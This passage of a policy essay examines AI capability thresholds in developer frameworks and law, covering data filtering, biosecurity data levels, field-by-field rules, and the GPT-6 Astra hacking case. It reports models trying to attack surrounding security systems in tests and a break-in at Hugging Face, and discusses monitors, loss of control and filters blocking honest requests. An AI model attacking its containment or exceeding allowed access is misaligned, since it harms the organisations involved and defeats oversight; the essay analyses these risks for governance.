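However, Opus 4.6 was far better at reproducing known flaws than at exploiting them, so the two skills can develop at different times. A developer could perhaps hold back exploit writing while keeping much of the skill defenders need. The two-copy experiment proposed for Mythos Preview could test this if the developer also left security documents out of one copy's training data and measured how well each copy repairs flaws. If the copy without security documents did worse only on questions about known techniques, the filtering would have removed facts but left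 the dangerous skill in place.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

If people can undo filtering by training on the removed data, the protection depends on how hard that data is to get. In February 2026, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues) proposed controlling the most dangerous data. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels for data about pathogens. The levels are meant to match the controls on data to how much it could add to a model's dangerous abilities, such as predicting which changes would make a pandemic virus spread more easily.

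Most biological data would stay open. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) compares the proposed controls to those on sensitive health records, which researchers can use under conditions but can't simply download. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, a co-author of the proposal, argues for restricting only the most dangerous functional data, which records what a biological sequence does and not just the sequence itself. More than 100 researchers have endorsed the general idea of controlling data to keep AI from helping make biological weapons.

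The most direct objection comes from *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), in which a reader at the University of Virginia praises the proposal but asks how it would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic. Laboratories around the world immediately needed data on a new and dangerous virus, which is also the kind of data the levels might restrict. The general reply is that the controls would cover only a narrow band of data, and that good governance and scientific progress don't conflict. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because data on a new pandemic virus could fall within that band. An emergency exemption would help, but only if someone could grant it within days and decide when it should end.

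Another problem is that nobody can recall data that is already public. Maiwald and colleagues note that most of the relevant data for protein models is in the public domain, so controls would mainly protect data that scientists have yet to produce or publish. That may still be a lot worth protecting. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on a report by the US National Academies, says good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. O'Brien and colleagues likewise suspect that getting good data would be a bigger obstacle to restoring dangerous knowledge than the computation.

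The protein study gives the proposal some experimental support. Its models needed data from a viral family to become good at that family, and data from other families didn't help much. Restricting data from a few families could therefore limit models' skill with those families without reducing their skill in the rest of biology. The study and the companion paper share two authors, so a replication by another team, with a different kind of model, would be valuable.

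Controls on data would also have to fit with policies that encourage its use in training. Axios points to the White House's Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up research by training AI on massive scientific datasets. A government could do both by letting approved researchers train models on restricted data in secure facilities, but those models would need controls too, since they would have learned what the data contains.

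The COVID-19 objection is partly testable. Researchers could take the datasets that scientists shared in the first months of 2020, assign each one a level under the proposed rules, and estimate how long approval would have delayed the work that depended on it. If only a few datasets fell into the restricted levels and vaccine development needed none of them, the objection would be much weaker.

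## Rules that differ by field

Controls on virus data would apply to a small part of one field. Most rules for advanced AI models also cover only a few fields, mainly biological weapons, hacking and AI research, and require stronger safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold in one of them. Medicine, law and teaching have much older rules, which depend on who gives the advice or what a product is for. A general-purpose chatbot can become much better at medicine, law or teaching without triggering new requirements under either set of rules.

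### The fields that developers track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are the companies' own rules for severe risks. All three cover biological weapons and AI that speeds up AI research, but they differ on most other risks.

| Field | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
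| Biological and chemical weapons | High and Critical levels | Two thresholds, for known and new weapons | Tracked and critical levels, which also cover nuclear and radiological weapons |
| Hacking | High and Critical levels | No separate threshold | Critical level |
| AI research | High and Critical levels | One threshold | Critical levels |
| Manipulating people | Not tracked | No threshold | Critical level |
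| A model acting against its developer | Under study, no levels | One threshold | Tracked level |

OpenAI tracks a field only if it could lead to a harm that is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The list of tracked fields also reflects judgement. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework in 2025 (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*), while Google DeepMind still has a critical level for persuasion.

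OpenAI rates a model High if its skills significantly increase an existing risk, and Critical if they could create a new kind of threat. In biology, a High model gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. A Critical model helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering without human involvement. In hacking, a High model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit flaws that matter in practice. A Critical model can automatically find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or invent and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction.

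Anthropic's lower biological threshold resembles OpenAI's High level. The upper threshold applies to a model that could replace the few hundred specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. The policy has no separate threshold for hacking, although Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking skill.

Google DeepMind defines a critical level as the minimum set of skills a model would need to cause severe harm by one of the main foreseeable routes. In April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels for some fields. It also sets alert thresholds to give warning before a model reaches a critical level.

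### Who decides and what follows

Each company decides for itself whether a model has reached a level. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision and inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on other companies' models posing similar risks, the board and the trust must also approve. Google DeepMind uses internal governance bodies and may consult outside experts. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the tracked levels but calls the new governance section thin.

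The consequences differ more than the definitions do. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a model rated High, and during development for one rated Critical. Google DeepMind requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, and it may consider whether other public models are just as capable and less well protected, which is the moving baseline described earlier.

Anthropic used to commit to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful companies pause alone, the least careful will set the pace of development. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and requires a public risk report every three to six months. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that it's better for a company to be honest about the limits of what it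 will do alone than to leave promises in place that it won't keep, but warns that competitors may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### The uneven profile of GPT-5.6

One model can have different ratings in different fields. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, rates all three models in the family, Sol, Terra and Luna, High in biology and hacking but not in AI self-improvement. A model would be rated High in self-improvement if it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.

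The models are also uneven within hacking. Sol and Terra could find flaws and write parts of exploits, but in tests they couldn't carry out a whole attack on a well-defended target by themselves, so they stayed below Critical.

In response to the two High ratings, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor Sol's and Terra's internal activity on sensitive subjects and can stop an answer partway through. Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those of earlier models.

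The model also became better at medicine. On HealthBench Professional, which tests tasks that clinicians use AI for, the score adjusted for answer length rose from 51.8 for GPT-5.5 to 60.5 for Sol. On the older, more general HealthBench, it rose by only half a point. The 8.7-point gain on HealthBench Professional is about as large as GPT-Rosalind's gain on laboratory troubleshooting. The Rosalind result was evidence about catastrophic risk, but no health score can move a model to a higher level because the framework has no levels for medicine.

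### The fields named in law

Lawmakers have largely adopted the same list.

| Rule | Fields named | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Voluntary, published in July 2025 as one way to meet binding duties that the European Commission has had power to enforce since August 2026 |
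| California's SB 53 | Help with the same weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; a model evading control | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Close to California's list, after amendments | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The EU list is the least fixed of the three because, under the Code, developers are also expected to look for other large-scale risks, including those to public health.

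None of these rules sets the levels itself. California's law requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk, follow it and report serious incidents, but each developer writes its own framework. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to comply with the California law and the EU Code. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. An attack that killed 100 people would fall under this document but would not meet the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

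The legal lists have also added fields that the companies had left out. Anthropic covers hacking in its compliance framework for California, though its own policy has no threshold for it. OpenAI's compliance framework lists manipulation but sets no levels for it, because OpenAI thinks monitoring after release usually works better than testing beforehand. Monitoring is probably the best way to catch a coordinated influence campaign, but a developer could also test how persuasive a model is before release, since Hackenburg and colleagues have measured this in controlled experiments.

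### Older rules for professions and products

Product and professional law depends on what a product is for and who is acting, rather than how skilled the product or person is. In the United States and the European Union, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating patients. US law exempts some software that advises health professionals, provided they can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. The Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026.

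The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients. A general chatbot usually falls outside the medical device rules anyway, because its maker doesn't offer it for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI says even ChatGPT Health is intended to support medical care, not to diagnose or treat.

American states forbid people to practise medicine or law without a licence, but how these laws apply to a chatbot is unsettled and is one of the issues in Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI. A few states have written newer rules. Since January 2026, California has barred AI products from implying that they are licensed health professionals. Illinois has barred companies since August 2025 from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. Both rules restrict how a company presents or sells a service, regardless of how good its advice is.

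The EU's AI Act treats AI in education as high-risk when it is used to decide who gets into a school or course, evaluate what students have learned, judge what level of education suits someone, or watch for cheating in exams. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The matching duties for AI in medical devices that need outside assessment moved to August 2028. In the legal field, the high-risk category covers tools that help judges research and interpret the law, but not a chatbot that drafts a complaint for someone without a lawyer.

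### Why everyday harms fall between the two systems

Bad medical advice could do enough damage to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Draelos and colleagues estimated two million unsafe answers a month for the United States. If one in 10,000 of those answers led to a death, about 2,400 people would die each year. The one-in-10,000 share is invented, since nobody has measured the real one.

These deaths would still fall outside the thresholds. People got bad medical advice long before 2021, so the harm isn't new, and a developer can correct a model that keeps making the same mistake. Each death would also be a separate incident, so the deaths would never be added together to reach California's limit of 50. Legal and teaching harms are even further from the thresholds. A court can dismiss a hopeless claim, though the other side may not recover its costs, and a student who learned too little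 algebra can study it again.

Professional and product law covers more of these cases, but leaves a large gap when people use a general chatbot on their own. A doctor who follows a chatbot's bad advice remains answerable to the patient, and a judge can penalise a lawyer who files invented citations. The participants in the Oxford trial had no such professional between them and the chatbot, and neither did the high-school students in Turkey who copied answers from GPT Base. In the EU, a tutoring product that assesses pupils' answers to choose their next exercise will probably count as high-risk, but a chatbot that does their homework probably won't. Consumer protection and liability law may still apply, but usually only after someone has been harmed.

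The two systems also leave a gap when a model improves. Thresholds depend on what a model can do, but only in the listed fields. Product law covers medicine, but whether it applies depends on the maker's intended purpose for the product. GPT-5.6's improvement at clinical tasks crossed no threshold and didn't change its intended purpose, but its users may have started trusting it with more serious questions.

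A rule based on how many people rely on a model could close part of this gap. A regulator could require any company whose chatbot answers more than, say, a million health questions a month to run a trial like Oxford's before each major release.

### Professional advice and malicious use in 20 models

Some evidence suggests that developers have worked harder on preventing misuse than on making models' advice safe. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested models against a written safety policy for each of ten subjects, using 25 difficult prompts per subject that a program generated. An AI rater judged whether the answers complied. In tests from May and June 2025, an average of 91.8% of answers complied with the policy on malicious use, such as phishing and fraud. For unqualified professional advice, the average was 53.8%, and individual models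 ranged from 20% to 90%.

The difference is weaker evidence of danger than it looks. The policy on professional advice bans medical, psychological, legal or financial advice without a clear disclaimer, so a correct and useful answer could fail just because it left one out. Sharma and colleagues found that such disclaimers had almost disappeared by 2025. The prompts also varied in difficulty between subjects, and Contreras works for the company that sells the testing tool.

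The advice policy was also the hardest to apply. A second AI system checked whether the rater had applied the policies consistently, and Contreras discarded the 24 prompts where the rater hadn't. Five of these were about professional advice, more than for any other subject, and none were about malicious use. In one discarded prompt, someone who had found a lump asked whether to worry. Writing a rule for what a model should tell this person is much harder than agreeing that it shouldn't write a phishing email.

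### Cryptographic weaknesses outside the list

A fixed list can also miss dangers as serious as those it names. Cryptography is the mathematics that protects messages, payments and software updates. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that they had restricted access to some of their findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. They had told the US government about the weaknesses they found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public.

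Neither company's published levels fit this case well. OpenAI's levels for hacking describe exploits and attacks on computer systems. A theoretical weakness in an encryption method may threaten every system that uses the method, even if no working attack exists. Repairing it may also take longer than patching one program, because many organisations would have to replace the method. Finding such a weakness is largely a mathematical skill, and none of the three frameworks tracks mathematics.

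The frameworks also mostly limit who can use a model and protect it from theft. In this case, the sensitive item was a discovery the company had already made. Blocking users' questions about cryptography wouldn't stop an employee from leaking the result, so the companies had to restrict the findings.

The companies were evidently able to act without a threshold that fitted, which favours flexible judgement. But nobody outside a company can predict what it will do when no published rule applies. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the National Security Agency had asked for a pause, with any further work left to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their statement. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*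 (2026), supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because others may make the same discoveries. A threshold written in advance could at least have settled who should be told and how soon.

### A threshold met on expected progress

AI research is an unusual field to track because skill in it can speed up progress in every other field. Anthropic considers its threshold for AI research met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. For the second condition, the company must "observe or expect" the rate of progress to double, and automated research must plausibly be a substantial cause.

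The baseline is either the rate of progress Anthropic would otherwise expect or the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, whichever is faster. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, training becomes nine times as effective in a normal year, through three times as much computation and methods three times as efficient. At double the rate, it would become 9 × 9, or 81, times as effective in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress, since they might still have to wait for computers to finish their experiments.

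On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Five days earlier, METR had estimated, using internal data, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The two statements are compatible because METR's estimate covered only well-specified tasks, while the threshold is about AI capabilities overall.

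Acting on an expectation is sensible here because a company that waited until it had clearly seen a doubling could be well into the acceleration before its safeguards were ready. However, outsiders can't check an expectation against a test score. METR provides the best available check, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version, saying that this evidence could speed up other developers.

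If a model meets the threshold, and Anthropic's next risk report covers it but leaves out information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk, at least one external reviewer must see a nearly complete version of the report and comment publicly. The reviewer can criticise the decision but can't block it. When a model meets the threshold, Anthropic also promises to delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model.

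OpenAI's Critical level in the same field is much harder to reach. It requires either a superhuman AI researcher or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company that doubled its pace could therefore cross Anthropic's only threshold for AI research and still be well below OpenAI's highest one.

### What Astra showed about thresholds

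GPT-6 Astra is the best evidence that thresholds can change what a company does. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after tests over the previous few days, the company could not rule out a Critical rating in hacking. OpenAI paused any work on the model that was not being done under stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, after the model found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

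The safeguards improved as well. With its new training, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the assigned task, Sol tried this 56% of the time without production safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI might have made some of these changes anyway, especially after its models broke into Hugging Face in July, but the rating meant it had a public commitment to meet before release.

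The same case supports the objection that companies discover dangerous skills too late. Safeguards for a Critical model are supposed to apply during development, yet OpenAI recognised that Astra might be Critical only after the model existed and could already do the work. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its earlier monitoring did not cover every training run in which models used tools.

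The break-in at Hugging Face is an even clearer warning, because Astra wasn't involved and OpenAI had not rated any earlier model Critical. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, the lack of those safeguards during an internal test mattered more than the rating. A threshold that takes effect mainly at release can't prevent harm before release.

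OpenAI also had to decide what a Critical rating required while it was already dealing with one. Its framework called for halting development until the company had specified adequate safeguards. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out that these safeguards were still unspecified when the current version appeared in 2025. In August OpenAI announced stricter controls, let the work that met them continue and paused the rest. That may well have been reasonable, but OpenAI wrote the standard itself, judged that it had met it and released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

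### Vague levels and companies judging themselves

Many of the definitions depend on words such as "meaningful" and "significantly". OpenAI's High level in biology requires a model to give meaningful help to people with basic training, which is roughly what Active Site's trial measured. The trial's combined estimate for all five tasks, calculated afterwards, was compatible with AI doing anything from cutting success by about a quarter to multiplying it by 2.6. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether that result meant the models had reached the level.

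OpenAI sometimes deals with this uncertainty by treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule that out. This is cautious, but a High rating may then reflect a lack of evidence as much as a proven skill. Google DeepMind can respond to an alert by moving the alert threshold, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. That may be right when a test turns out to be too easy, but it also lets a company dismiss an inconvenient warning.

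More precise levels would also have problems. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws. If the threshold had been a fixed score on ExploitBench, it might have measured memory instead of skill. Some vagueness in the levels lets experts use better evidence as it appears.

Who interprets the evidence therefore matters more. A company that has spent heavily on a model has a reason to doubt that it is dangerous, and none of the three frameworks lets an outsider overrule the company. It would be better to keep the flexible definitions but have an independent reviewer with full access publish its own rating before release. If the reviewer and the company disagreed, the stricter rating could apply until they had run another test. The delay could be expensive, so the reviewer would need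 a deadline.

### The cost to honest users

Thresholds also take useful help away from people who mean no harm. OpenAI acknowledges that its checks on Astra can slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security and tasks that seem unrelated to hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the limits will keep some agencies and businesses from repairing their own weaknesses. OpenAI estimates that its internal monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation used by the work it monitors.

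The number of honest requests a filter blocks can grow quickly as the filter becomes stricter. Suppose an old filter blocks 100 requests, half of them real attacks, and a new one blocks 1,000. Even if the new filter catches twice as many attacks, it blocks 900 honest requests instead of 50. OpenAI lets people retry a blocked GPT-5.6 request on a weaker model, which helps with routine work but not with problems that only the stronger model can solve. Trusted access can help more of the people who need the full model.

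The main argument for setting thresholds by field is that the alternatives would probably be worse. A single limit on general ability would restrict clinicians and teachers because the same model is good at hacking. Having no limits would give anyone access to the most dangerous skills. Separate thresholds let OpenAI release GPT-5.6's medical improvements widely while blocking far more hacking requests. To keep the list of fields current, developers could publish their evidence for including or leaving out each field, and review it whenever a model makes an unexpected discovery like those in cryptography.
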